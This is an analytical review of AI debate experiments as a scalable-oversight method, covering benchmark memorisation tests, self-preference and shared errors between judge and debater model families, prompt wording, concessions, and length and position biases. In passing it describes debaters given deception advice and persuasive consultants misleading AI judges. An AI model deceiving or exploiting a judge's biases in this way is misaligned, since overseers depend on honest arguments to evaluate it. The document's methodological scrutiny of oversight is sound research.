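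The most direct test is to change the names of the characters and places in the story, generate new debates from the altered text, and see whether judge accuracy falls. *Beyond Math* (2024) used this method on story questions with three models and found that accuracy fell. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) used it on 508 questions about dialogue scenes, keeping the plot and dialogue intact. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 to 9.7 points for four of the five models. Drops of that size would equal a substantial part of many reported gains from debate.

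Unfamiliar names can make a story harder to follow, so a fall in accuracy after renaming does not prove that a model remembers the text. Human judges could serve as a control in a debate experiment. They have no memory of the stories, so any drop in their accuracy would measure the effect of the renaming itself.

An easier variant keeps the transcript unchanged and varies only whether the prompt names its source. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) did this with 1,600 exchanges from a Reddit forum where users try to change each other's minds. Naming the forum changed the AI judge's accuracy by −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 2.3. For QuALITY, researchers could add the title and author to half of the transcripts. Finding no effect would be less reassuring than finding no effect from renaming, because a judge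 that already recognised the quotations would gain nothing from the title.

Asking a judge to complete a story tests whether it has memorised the wording. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) gave AI judges the first 150 words of student essays and compared their continuations with the original text. As a control, the researchers repeated this with essays generated after the judges' training ended. None of the 22 combinations of judge and essay collection showed unusual overlap. This method would miss a judge that remembers a story's plot but not its wording, so researchers should also ask the judge to summarise the story from its title and author alone.

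Khan and colleagues showed GPT-4-Turbo transcripts with only quotations, only arguments, or both. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone and lowest with arguments alone, in both debate and consultancy. This does not settle whether the judge remembered the stories from training. Quotations may help because they contain the answer, or because the story's exact words are the best prompt for a memory of it. Showing the judge quotations with the names changed would help to separate these explanations.

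Checking whether a model has memorised the answer labels requires a different test. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) corrected errors in a public answer key and checked whether models stuck to the old answers. Under the corrected key, GPT-5.5 gained 190 of the 211 corrected items and lost 5. Memorised labels would have produced the opposite result. QuALITY has few clear errors to use in this way. The 3% error rate that debaters estimated in the 2023 study implies about 12 errors in the 400 questions (calculated).

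A new, unpublished story would rule out all three kinds of memory. Writing and testing questions to QuALITY's standard would be expensive, but even 50 new questions would show whether an AI judge's accuracy drops sharply on stories it cannot have read.

### Does accuracy far below 100% rule out leakage?

In an online discussion of Kenton and colleagues' results, a reader asked whether the team had checked if the test questions had leaked into the models' training data. A team member doubted that they had checked in any depth. Such a check would be hard, and the team member said leakage should matter less when comparing protocols because it would affect all of them, hopefully to a similar extent.

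The reader suggested that memorised answers might explain why debate often did no better than direct answering. The team member replied that leakage could not have a large effect, because no method came close to 100% accuracy. The judge had evidently not memorised some of the answers, and debate could still help on those questions. The team member suspected that the choice of prompts mattered more.

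The reply is right that a judge remembering some of the answers cannot reduce a real gain from debate to exactly zero. If the judge remembers a share *k* of the answers under every protocol, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − *k*, which is zero only if debate does not help or the judge remembers every answer.

The effect of memorisation could still be large. A judge that scores 70% in direct answering could remember up to 40% of the answers and guess the rest. A 10-point gain on the questions it doesn't remember would then shrink to 6 points overall. At 85%, the judge could remember up to 70%, and the gain would shrink to 3 points. Detecting a 6-point gain takes nearly three times as many judgements as detecting a 10-point gain, and a 3-point gain takes about eleven times as many (all figures calculated). With 128 questions per task, a gain that small could easily be mistaken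 for no gain.

The assumption that leakage affects all protocols similarly also fails if quotations prompt a judge to recall text it read in training. On tasks with a hidden article, only the judges in debate and consultancy see quotations from it. Leakage could then make debate and consultancy look better than direct answering, even if accuracy stayed well below 100% under every protocol.

### Mathematics, science and coding questions

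When nothing is hidden from the judge, the question usually contains everything needed to answer it, so the main concerns are answer recall and label recall. Both raise the judge's accuracy when it answers directly, which leaves less room for debate to improve it. Contamination may therefore be one reason for debate's weak results on these tasks, but it is a poor explanation for debate's successes.

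The risk varies between benchmarks. Kenton and colleagues say that models probably know much more about BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, than about QuALITY. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also used both sets. On BoolQ, stronger judges and debaters mostly performed no better than weaker ones, while on QuALITY performance changed with model strength. Judges that answer BoolQ questions from their own knowledge would produce this pattern, but it may have other causes.

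*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) rated the contamination risk as moderate for BoolQ and for the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and as low for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The ratings are based partly on how much the wording and length of responses varied. This is weak evidence, because a model can word its working differently each time and still give a memorised answer.

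Some ways of turning a benchmark into a debate can reduce the problem. For GSM8K, Kenton and colleagues had a model write 32 programs per problem and paired one that gave the right result with one that did not. A judge that remembers the final number still has to work out which program produces it. Their logic task, PrOntoQA, uses artificial worlds with statements such as "Fae is a cat", so researchers can generate as many new questions as they need. In the 2026 coding experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judge assessed newly written solutions, many of them to tasks the team had revised. A memorised reference solution could still help the judge, but there is no published label for whether a new solution is correct.

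The debaters' memory also matters more on tasks such as mathematics than on QuALITY, where they have the text in front of them. A debater that remembers the answer to a mathematics problem may appear more capable than the judge without being better at mathematics. The experiment would then test how well a judge learns from a debater that has already seen the answer, and the result may not carry over to problems nobody has solved.

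### Asking the judge before the debate

Carro and colleagues argue that recording each judge's answer before the debate, as a baseline, separates the effect of the debate from what the judge already knew. This baseline accounts for answer recall and label recall, and it shows which individual answers changed, but it does not account for prompted recall, which begins only when the judge reads the transcript.

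Label recall was unlikely in their experiment because the team wrote all 100 pairs of statements itself, but this protection is temporary because the team has now published its data. Prompted recall is also less of a flaw with their questions, which concern real technology. If a debater's argument reminds the judge of a relevant fact, the debate has helped in a way that it could also help in practice. On QuALITY, such a reminder would defeat the purpose of hiding the story.

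A judge that answers before the debate may be less likely to change its answer afterward. With an AI judge, researchers can avoid this by asking a separate copy of the model for the initial answer. They can also record probabilities instead of a forced choice, which would reveal partial memories that leave the judge only 60% or 65% confident in an answer.

With a small addition, the method would also test for prompted recall. Before the debate, researchers could show a third copy of the judge a few quotations from the story that have no bearing on the question, then ask the question again. If accuracy rose, the judge would be remembering the story, because the quotations could not have supplied the answer.

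## AI judges drawn from the same model families as the debaters

In the main AI-judged experiments of 2024, GPT-4-Turbo argued both sides, selected the arguments and delivered the verdict. Models from one family (a developer's related models, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini) tend to share training data and methods, so even a judge that has never read the story being debated may respond to arguments much as the debaters would. Carro and colleagues also used related models in a later study, with Claude Sonnet 4 judging debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

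### How a shared family can distort verdicts

A judge may favour text that resembles its own. In a debate between two different models, this bias helps whichever one is related to the judge. When both debaters are copies of one model, their text should be about equally familiar to the judge, so the bias should not favour either one. It can still distort the consultancy baseline, where a single model argues for one answer without an opponent. A judge that trusts familiar text will agree with the consultant too often. Because half of all consultants defend the wrong answer, this moves the judge's accuracy towards 50%, and debate's measured advantage over consultancy grows.

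The judge and debaters may also share blind spots. If a family of models tends to accept a certain bad inference, the debater on the correct side may fail to challenge it and the judge may fail to notice it. The error can then decide a debate between copies of the same model, because it helps whichever side relies on it.

If the judge model also scores the candidate arguments in best-of-N, the selected arguments are tuned to that judge and may be less convincing to another.

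| | Debate between copies of one model | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring familiar text | Neither side gains | Judge agrees too often, so accuracy moves towards 50% |
| Shared errors | Help the side that relies on the error | Help a consultant who relies on the error |
| Tuning to the judge | Accuracy rose in the 2024 experiments | Accuracy fell in the 2024 experiments |

### GPT-4-Turbo as debater, scorer and judge

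Khan and colleagues tested AI judges on the 47 questions from their human trial. GPT-4-Turbo was right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% when answering directly. If each question counts once per protocol, the 95% interval for debate's 22-point lead over consultancy is about 3 to 40 points (calculated).

A copy of GPT-4-Turbo without access to the story selected each argument from 16 candidates. It read each candidate beside a stand-in for the opponent's argument, "My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong," and estimated the probability that the debater's answer was correct. The candidate with the highest estimate went into the debate. In one published example, two candidates scored 99.98% and 95.4%, calculated from log-probabilities. Both were convincing, so the choice depended on a small difference in this particular model's response.

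Consultants went through the same selection. As *N* rose, consultants defending wrong answers gained more persuasiveness than those defending right ones, and judge accuracy fell in consultancy but rose in debate. Debate's lead over consultancy was 22 points with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and 10 points with human judges on the same questions. Tuning would produce a difference in this direction, although people and GPT-4-Turbo differ in many other ways.

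A larger check used 400 questions, which reduces the margin of error on an accuracy near 76% from about 12 points to 4 (calculated). Debate beat both baselines with every AI judge and closed about 60% of the gap between direct answering and reading the story. The paper's AI judges included Claude 2.1 and Mixtral 8x7B as well as GPT models, and all read the same GPT-4-Turbo transcripts. Debate's lead therefore does not depend on the judge and debaters sharing a model family, although the size of the lead might.

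### Changing the scorer and the judge

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of tuning by replacing the scorer with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes it an assistant. GPT-4-Turbo remained the judge, but its accuracy fell, and the link between a debater's persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy weakened. They concluded that the two models prefer different arguments. In the main experiments, they used the same model as scorer and judge to maximise debate accuracy, so the 76% is a favourable estimate of how well debate works with a judge that had no part in selecting the arguments.

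The size of the tuning effect is uncertain. GPT-4-Base strongly prefers answers in one position, so it may just be a poor scorer. The team also reused the persuasiveness ratings from its original tournament, although the new scorer may have changed how persuasive each debater was. Both scorers are versions of GPT-4, so the result suggests that arguments can be tuned to one model without suiting closely related models.

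The ratings came from a tournament of 20 debaters built from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. They played 40 matches, each on 291 questions. GPT-4-Turbo judged first, and Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo then judged the same transcripts. The three judges agreed on which debaters were in the top three and on the order of the bottom four, but disagreed about the middle. Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 came fourth with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, seventh with Claude 2.1 and eighth with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

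Claude 2.1 ranked its own best-of-16 version lower than GPT-4-Turbo did, which is the opposite of favouritism. Khan and colleagues suggest that the scorer had picked arguments to suit GPT-4-Turbo. Across the six matches between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, each judge also gave its own model a lower win rate than the other judge did. GPT-4-Turbo won 52.7% when it was the judge and 55.2% when Claude 2.1 was (calculated). In the only one of these matches without selection by a scorer, the figures were 58.2% and 60.7%.

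GPT-3.5-Turbo looks more biased. In its six matches against Claude models, it won 44% of verdicts when it was the judge, compared with 40% when Claude 2.1 judged and 33% when GPT-4-Turbo judged (calculated). But it was also a weak judge, and a judge that struggles to tell good arguments from bad ones pulls every win rate towards 50%. That alone would have raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's win rate, because it lost most of these debates. The tournament data cannot separate this effect from favouritism.

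Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign that judges favoured debaters built on their own model. More persuasive debaters also made all three judges more accurate, so this trend does not require the scorer and judge to match.

AI judges' ratings are a poor guide to what persuades people. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of −60, and Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 had 79. This gap implies that AI judges should prefer Claude 2.1 in about 69% of debates between them (calculated from the ratings). Yet human judges' accuracy was very similar for the two models when each debated a copy of itself.

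*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, a later debate study, also found little sign of family effects. It ran seven tournaments with the same four debaters and a different judge in each. Six of the seven judges, including Mistral Large, which was also a debater, produced identical rankings. A judge could raise the win rate of a debater from its own family by a few points without changing the ranking, so this result mainly rules out large effects.

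### Favouritism outside debate

Research on AI judges outside debate often finds that they favour answers from their own model family, usually slightly. This bias is hard to measure because those answers may simply be better. Researchers can account for this by comparing how related and unrelated judges rate the same answers.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested judges from four families of open-weight models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. The judges compared answers to 194 prompts and never assessed their own text. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from the related judge than from the other three, averaging 6.7. The effect shrank by 61% when the researchers accounted for how predictable each judge found the wording. Familiar wording may therefore explain much of the preference, though the researchers do not claim that it is the cause.

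If so, hiding which model wrote a text will not help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

Other studies found smaller or inconsistent effects:

- *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found modest leniency towards their own families among judges from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families.
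- *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own text. Weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own text too low.
- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own.

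*User as Code* (2026) replaced a Gemini 3 Flash judge with Claude Opus 4.7, and the rankings of seven systems stayed the same. This is little evidence against favouritism, because Gemini 3 Flash had generated the answers for all seven systems. A judge's preference for its own model family would not have favoured one system over another, just as it would not favour either side in a debate between copies of the same model.

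A judge's preference of about 7 points for its own model family could decide many close matches between different debaters. It matters much less for the main accuracy figures, because most of those come from debates between copies of one model. It could affect consultancy scores more, since a judge that trusts related models would make debate's lead over consultancy look larger.

### Errors that judges and debaters share

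Two accurate models will often be right about the same questions by chance, so a measure of shared errors has to subtract this overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency:

*k* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Here *c*_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and *c*_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. A value of 0 means independent errors, and 1 means the models always err together. Goel and colleagues extend the measure to use the models' probabilities and to distinguish different wrong answers to the same question.

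Suppose the debater on the correct side overlooks a decisive flaw in 20% of debates, and the judge, without help, would also overlook it in 20%. If their errors are independent, both miss the flaw in 4% of debates. If their errors are correlated, with *k* at 0.5, both miss it in 12% (calculated). An unrelated judge with the same individual accuracy would therefore catch more of the flaws the debater missed than a related judge would.

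Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark free-text answers by 39 models to exam-style questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

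These judges saw answers without any debate. In a debate, an opponent's criticism might alert the judge to an error it would otherwise miss, but an opponent that is a copy of the debater may overlook the error too. Shared errors are probably a greater risk in mathematics or coding than on QuALITY. When the story is hidden from the judge, even a judge from a different model family cannot spot a passage the debaters left out, so shared errors mostly concern how to interpret the quoted text.

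Choosing a judge from another developer may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models, and its best three-judge panel, which combined two Phi models with a Qwen model, was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. The researchers attribute the tiny improvement to shared errors.

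Carro and colleagues had more success with mixed panels. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, while panels drawn from five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. The prompts gave all these judges a true or false belief about the topic beforehand, which explains the low starting scores. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models alone.

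### Claude Opus 4.5 before eight AI judges

The same 2026 study has the best recent comparison of single judges from different families. The table shows how the five commercial judges performed when the prompt gave them no beliefs. The numbers of switched verdicts are calculated, and the p-values include the study's correction for multiple tests.

| Judge | Before | After | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | p-value |
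|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 2 | 13 | 0.044 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 11 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0 | 6 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 11 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 17 | 5 | 0.068 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only judge from the debaters' model family, and its accuracy fell by 6 points, the largest drop of any commercial judge (calculated p = 0.017 before the correction). Shared errors could explain the drop, but favouritism could not easily do so because both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

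This is suggestive, but Claude Sonnet 4 may be bad at judging debates in general, and the experiment had no debaters from other families and no second Claude judge to check this. Unrelated judges also did badly, with accuracy falling from 72.3% to 47.5% for a small Gemma model, from 74.4% to 62.8% for a Llama model and from 68.2% to 58.6% for a Qwen model, although only the Gemma result was significant.

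Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. The judge may too readily accept arguments from models in its own family, or it may accept them from any confident adviser. The researchers did not test consultancy with the other AI judges, so the result cannot show which explanation is right.

The differences between judges also changed with the prompt. When the researchers gave judges a false belief about the topic, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. If a shared family were the main reason for Claude Sonnet 4's errors, GPT-5.2 should not have done worse under the same instructions.

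Carro and colleagues suggest instead that debate works best with a moderate capability gap. They think Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debater in ability, and the open-weight models too weak to evaluate its arguments. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge: debate could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. But GPT-5.2 improved even though it is newer than Claude Sonnet 4 and probably closer in ability to Claude Opus 4.5, so the gap in ability does not fully explain the results either.

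### Thousands of judgements on 100 questions

The study's 75,000 or more AI judgements all concern the same 100 pairs of statements. Each judge in the table saw every debate twice, with the order of the arguments swapped, and so gave about 200 verdicts. Two verdicts on the same arguments are unlikely to be independent.

If every switch happened in both orders, GPT-5.2's 13 improvements and 2 losses would represent about 7 questions and 1 question, giving p = 0.07 even before correcting for multiple tests. Claude Sonnet 4's 17 losses and 5 improvements would represent about 9 and 3, giving p = 0.15 (both p-values calculated). The real p-values probably lie between these and the uncorrected p-values from counting each verdict separately.

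Carro and colleagues justify treating verdicts as independent by reporting a correlation of at most 0.04 between verdicts on the same topic. Each topic has ten questions, each judged in two orders, so only one in 19 pairs of verdicts on a topic concerns the same question. If verdicts on different questions are unrelated, an average correlation of 0.04 across all pairs is compatible with a correlation of up to about 0.76 between the two verdicts on the same question (calculated).

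More verdicts from the same judges would reveal little about family effects. The unconditioned comparison includes only one Claude judge, and generalizing to Claude judges requires several.

### A crossed experiment

A clean test would pair every judge family with every debater family. Awuni and colleagues show that looking at one family at a time can mislead. Their Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than other families' answers, while their Yi judge showed no preference for Yi's. Answer quality distorted both results, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Compared with unrelated judges of the same answers, both judges favoured their own family by 7.6 points.

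Debate accuracy also needs to be adjusted for the judge's skill, because a good judge is more accurate with every debater. The next table uses invented figures for two model families, A and B.

| | Debaters from A | Debaters from B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from A | 70% | 76% |
| Judge from B | 80% | 82% |

An experiment with debaters from A alone would show that the related judge is 10 points less accurate, and readers might attribute the gap to the shared family. In the full table, A's judge is less accurate with both sets of debaters. Related pairs average 76% (70% and 82%) and unrelated pairs average 78%, so the family effect is only 2 points. The 2026 experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 provides one column of such a table.

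Researchers should also match the judges' ability as closely as possible. Averaging removes a constant difference in skill, but weak judges pull results towards 50%, and strong ones may have little room to improve. Researchers could test candidate judges on debates by a model from an unrelated family and select those with similar accuracy. Using two or more judges from each family would show whether an effect is shared across the family or specific to one model.

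Each kind of distortion needs a different comparison:

- **Shared errors:** Both debaters are copies of one model. If related judges are less accurate than unrelated judges after the adjustment above, shared errors are a likely cause.
- **Favouritism:** Debaters from different families face each other, and each defends the correct answer half of the time. The test is whether a judge picks its relative more often than unrelated judges do on the same transcripts.
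- **Tuning:** The debates run once without best-of-N and then with scorers from each family, while the judges stay the same. A gain that appears only when scorer and judge match would not carry over to other judges.

Such an experiment would be affordable with AI judges. Detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy between related and unrelated judge-debater pairs with 80% power would take about 500 questions with two model families, or 170 with four, if accuracy is around 80% and every judge sees every question with every debater. This calculation assumes that verdicts are independent, and fewer questions would be needed if the same questions are hard for every pair. Carro and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers could start by having GPT and Gemini models debate the same 100 questions.

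## How prompts, formats and task selection change the result

Rewording the judge's instructions can nearly halve debate's measured advantage. Elasky and colleagues had one AI judge assess the same coding debates and consultancies under two prompts. Debate's lead over consultancy in macro-F1 was 14.0 points with the original prompt and 7.3 points with a simpler one. Argument length, answer order and the number of rounds can also change results. So can the choice of task, which researchers often make during trial runs that their papers describe only briefly.

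### One judge, two prompts

The original prompt contained four instructions meant to make the judge careful: work through an example before deciding, treat the proposer's defence as biased, call a solution wrong only after finding an input on which it fails, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt.

The team then read debates in which the rebuttals had led the judge to reject a solution it would otherwise have accepted. The judge had often invented a counterexample, sometimes with arithmetic mistakes, and given it more weight than either debater's arguments. The team suspected that the four instructions encouraged this, so it removed them and reran only the judging step. Qwen3.5-122B wrote all the arguments, and the scores below are macro-F1.

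| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 (4.5 to 10.3) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 (0.8 to 5.8) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (−0.5 to 4.4) |

The simpler prompt hardly changed the debate scores, contrary to the team's expectation. But it raised the smaller judge's consultancy score by 8.2 points, so about half of debate's original lead over consultancy came from a prompt that made this judge worse at consultancy. The team thinks the original instructions led the judge to overrule correct solutions when it had seen only one side's argument. The critic's prompt contained no such instructions, so the judge and the critic were also working under unequal instructions.

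Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the estimate of debate's lead over consultancy that is robust to the prompt, but two prompts are weak evidence for that. The debate score barely changes between them, so the lead depends mostly on how well the consultancy prompt works. A prompt written to get the most out of consultancy might shrink the lead further.

With a different judge, gpt-oss-20B, the same edit lowered macro-F1 by 5.5 points in debate and by 2.4 points in consultancy, although the consultancy drop was not significant. The share of debate verdicts that the software could read also fell, from over 99% to 87%, so the deleted instructions had apparently been helping this model format its answers. Debate had no significant lead with this judge under either prompt. The team did not repeat the test on the logic puzzles, where debate's leads were 14.0 and 15.7 points, so it is unclear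 how much those leads depend on the prompt's wording.

### Instructions about quotations

Khan and colleagues found that, with their early prompts, the AI judge ignored the labels that mark quotations as verified or unverified and believed both kinds equally. They found this by altering transcripts for 150 questions, either removing the labels or marking one side's genuine quotations as unverified. Accuracy stayed about the same whichever side they altered.

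The researchers then explained the quotation system more explicitly and added advice about it to the judge's reasoning step. With the new prompt, the judge's accuracy was high when they marked the wrong side's quotations as unverified and low when they marked the correct side's, which showed that the judge was now using the labels. The earlier fault may have had little effect on debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which mostly quoted accurately, but it would have rewarded weaker debaters for inventing quotations.

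A single word in a prompt can also change how models respond. Kenton and colleagues adapted these prompts for their own study and changed "quote" to "passage". Models asked for a quote often looked only for lines spoken by a character, and found nothing to extract from articles without characters. Kenton and colleagues do not report how much the change affected accuracy.

A prompt that works well for one model may not suit another. Khan and colleagues first developed their debater prompts on Claude 2, but some of the improvements disappeared on GPT-4-Turbo, so they eventually tested each change on both model families. In one comparison, giving debaters a private space to think before arguing made both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo more persuasive. Having the debater confirm its assigned answer in an added message helped Claude 2.1 notably, mainly by reducing concessions. Telling debaters how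 the judge would assess them helped Claude 2.1 slightly and GPT-4-Turbo not at all.

### When the wrong side concedes

A debater or consultant concedes when it abandons its assigned answer. Developers train commercial models to be honest, so these models concede mostly when the assigned answer is wrong, sometimes even when the prompt forbids conceding.

When the debater defending the wrong answer concedes, accuracy rises without any improvement in judging. If that debater concedes in a share *c* of debates, and the judge is right in all of those and in a share *a* of the rest, overall accuracy is *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*. A judge who is right in 70% of contested debates would score 76% if the wrong side conceded in a fifth of all debates (calculated). The judge would lose the extra 6 points if the debaters were willing to lie instead of conceding.

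After Khan and colleagues reworded a small part of their consultant prompt, the consultant conceded on a further 3% of questions. By itself, this could raise consultancy accuracy by at most 1.5 points (calculated), because they ran each question once for each answer and only concessions by the consultant arguing for the wrong answer help the judge. That would slightly reduce debate's lead, while more concessions in debate would increase it. The effect of this one minor edit is small, but the team made many edits.

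Some prompts leaked the correct answer in less obvious ways. In one variant, a second model criticised each argument and the debater revised it. Debaters on the wrong side were more likely to mention the critique in their revised argument, which could reveal the answer to the judge, so the team discarded any argument containing the word "critique". The team also tried giving the debater on the wrong side a separate prompt with advice on deception. Accuracy improved, but usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer.

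For this reason, the team tuned its prompts for win rate, the share of verdicts a debater wins when it argues both sides. Suppose ordinary debaters win 75% of the time when they have the correct answer. A debater that always concedes when wrong would produce 100% judge accuracy against a copy of itself. Against an ordinary debater, it would win 75% of debates with the correct answer and none with the wrong one, an average of 37.5% (calculated). Tuning for win rate would therefore reject a debater that tuning for accuracy would select. Measuring win rate also doesn't require an answer key, so a developer could use it on questions that nobody can answer.

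Tuning debaters and consultants for win rate, however, widens debate's lead, because persuasive debaters raised accuracy in the 2024 experiments and persuasive consultants lowered it. The wider lead may be realistic, since training on human approval could also produce persuasive consultants, but its size depends partly on how much tuning the team did.

### Longer arguments and favoured positions

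A debater can also win more often by exploiting the judge's habits. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament on 291 questions in which they told Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. The GPT-4-Turbo judge rated debaters higher the longer their arguments were. Not all of this is bias, because longer arguments can contain more evidence, but the team found it hard to separate bias towards length from the benefit of added evidence. In early experiments, for example, it could not tell whether revised arguments won more often because they were better or just because they were longer.

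To enforce a strict length limit, the team asked debaters for 100 words, generated three candidates for each argument, and discarded those outside a range of 70 to 150 words. If too few remained, it truncated some of the long ones. Consultants could use twice as many words.

Kenton and colleagues told both debaters and consultants to write at most 150 words per turn. Over three rounds, judges could read up to 900 words of argument in a debate but only 450 in a consultancy (calculated). The extra text could explain some of debate's advantage over consultancy in that study. The effect is probably modest, because cutting both protocols from three rounds to one did not significantly change accuracy.

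AI judges also favour answers in certain positions. When Khan and colleagues swapped the order of the answers and arguments, GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict. They report that it stayed over 98% confident in 25% of cases, which probably means 25% of the reversed verdicts but could mean 25% of all cases. Either way, researchers can't rely on the judge's confidence to spot verdicts that depend on position. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the strongest position preference of the judges they tested.

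To correct for the effect of answer order, Khan and colleagues judged every debate in both orders and averaged the results. Kenton and colleagues did the same and found no significant difference in average accuracy, only slightly less variation. The two teams' results are compatible because they started from different procedures. In a private communication, Khan's team said that its single-order runs always put the correct answer first. A hypothetical judge that is right 82% of the time when the correct answer comes first and 70% when it comes second has an average accuracy of 76%. It would score 82% in such a run. Kenton's team randomised the order, which already removes this error from the average.

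A fixed answer order could also distort the comparison between protocols. Kenton and colleagues found stronger position preferences in debate than in other protocols, so always putting the correct answer in the favoured position would exaggerate debate's gain.

### Rounds and quotations

In a test of up to six rounds on 400 questions, Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds improved accuracy in consultancy but not in debate. GPT-4-Turbo was about as accurate in long debates as in short ones, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate after two rounds. In consultancy, further questioning may have made the judge less inclined to believe the consultant. A study with six rounds would therefore report a smaller lead for debate than one with two.

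The team chose three rounds because that lets each debater criticise its opponent and then defend itself. AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, so the team did not choose the number most favourable to debate.

GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate with quotations alone, and free argument gave the wrong side more ways to mislead. The team still kept the arguments because people find a debate more natural to read with them. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they mostly used the quotations to decide.

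Kenton and colleagues see these results as evidence of a weakness in QuALITY as a test. If the first round settles most questions, judges may gain nothing from hearing debaters expose flaws in each other's answers, a benefit central to the case for debate. If debate helps mainly because quotations are verified, the results may not carry over to problems with no such checking tool.

### Changes that made little difference

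Kenton and colleagues varied their set-up and concluded that most of the changes had little effect. They changed the number of rounds and the answer order, and compared simultaneous arguments with turn-taking, one generated argument per turn with the best of four, and judges who saw no worked examples with judges who saw six. Asking judges to reason step by step before answering tended to lower accuracy or make no difference. The team suspects that weak judges then follow their own reasoning and ignore better reasoning from the debaters.

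These results conflict less with the two-prompt comparison than they first seem to. The team mostly changed the structure of the debate and does not report testing different wordings of the same instructions. The one change that tended to matter, step-by-step reasoning, resembles an instruction that Elasky's team removed from its judge prompt.

The study could also have missed modest effects. It used 128 questions per task, or 384 across the three tasks with a hidden article. If judges are right about 75% of the time, comparing two settings on 384 questions each has 80% power only for differences of about 9 percentage points or more (calculated). Using the same questions in both settings increases power, but the study could still miss a change of 3 or 4 points.

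Khan and colleagues found that giving the judge up to four worked examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by 6 points but made GPT-3.5-Turbo less accurate. The examples were human debates about stories from the same dataset, so they may have helped more than examples would on other tasks.

Best-of-N also raised judge accuracy in the earlier study's debates, but the two studies use that name for different procedures. Khan's team scored each candidate argument separately, while Kenton's team asked the debater model to compare four candidates and pick the most persuasive.

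### Ten benchmarks before QuALITY

Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried debate on ten other benchmarks, with GPT-4 as both debater and judge and nothing hidden from the judge. Debate beat a single model on only one of them, TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. They also had Claude 2 judge debates between GPT-4 models, but it did no better on exam-style questions than when it answered alone. They reported these results in an appendix.

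On each of the ten benchmarks, the team compared debate with the single model's best score from four ways of prompting it. Choosing the highest score after seeing all four favours this baseline, because chance raises some of them. The judge was also no weaker than the debaters, so these tests provide little evidence about supervising a stronger model. Debate also failed in the experiments with Claude 2, which come closer to that situation.

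The team had reason to expect better results on QuALITY because the judge has to rely on the debaters and both sides have plenty to quote. Choosing it on those grounds is more defensible than picking whichever of eleven benchmarks gave the highest score. But the headline result, 76% accuracy with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, comes from a type of task on which the team had reason to think debate would work.

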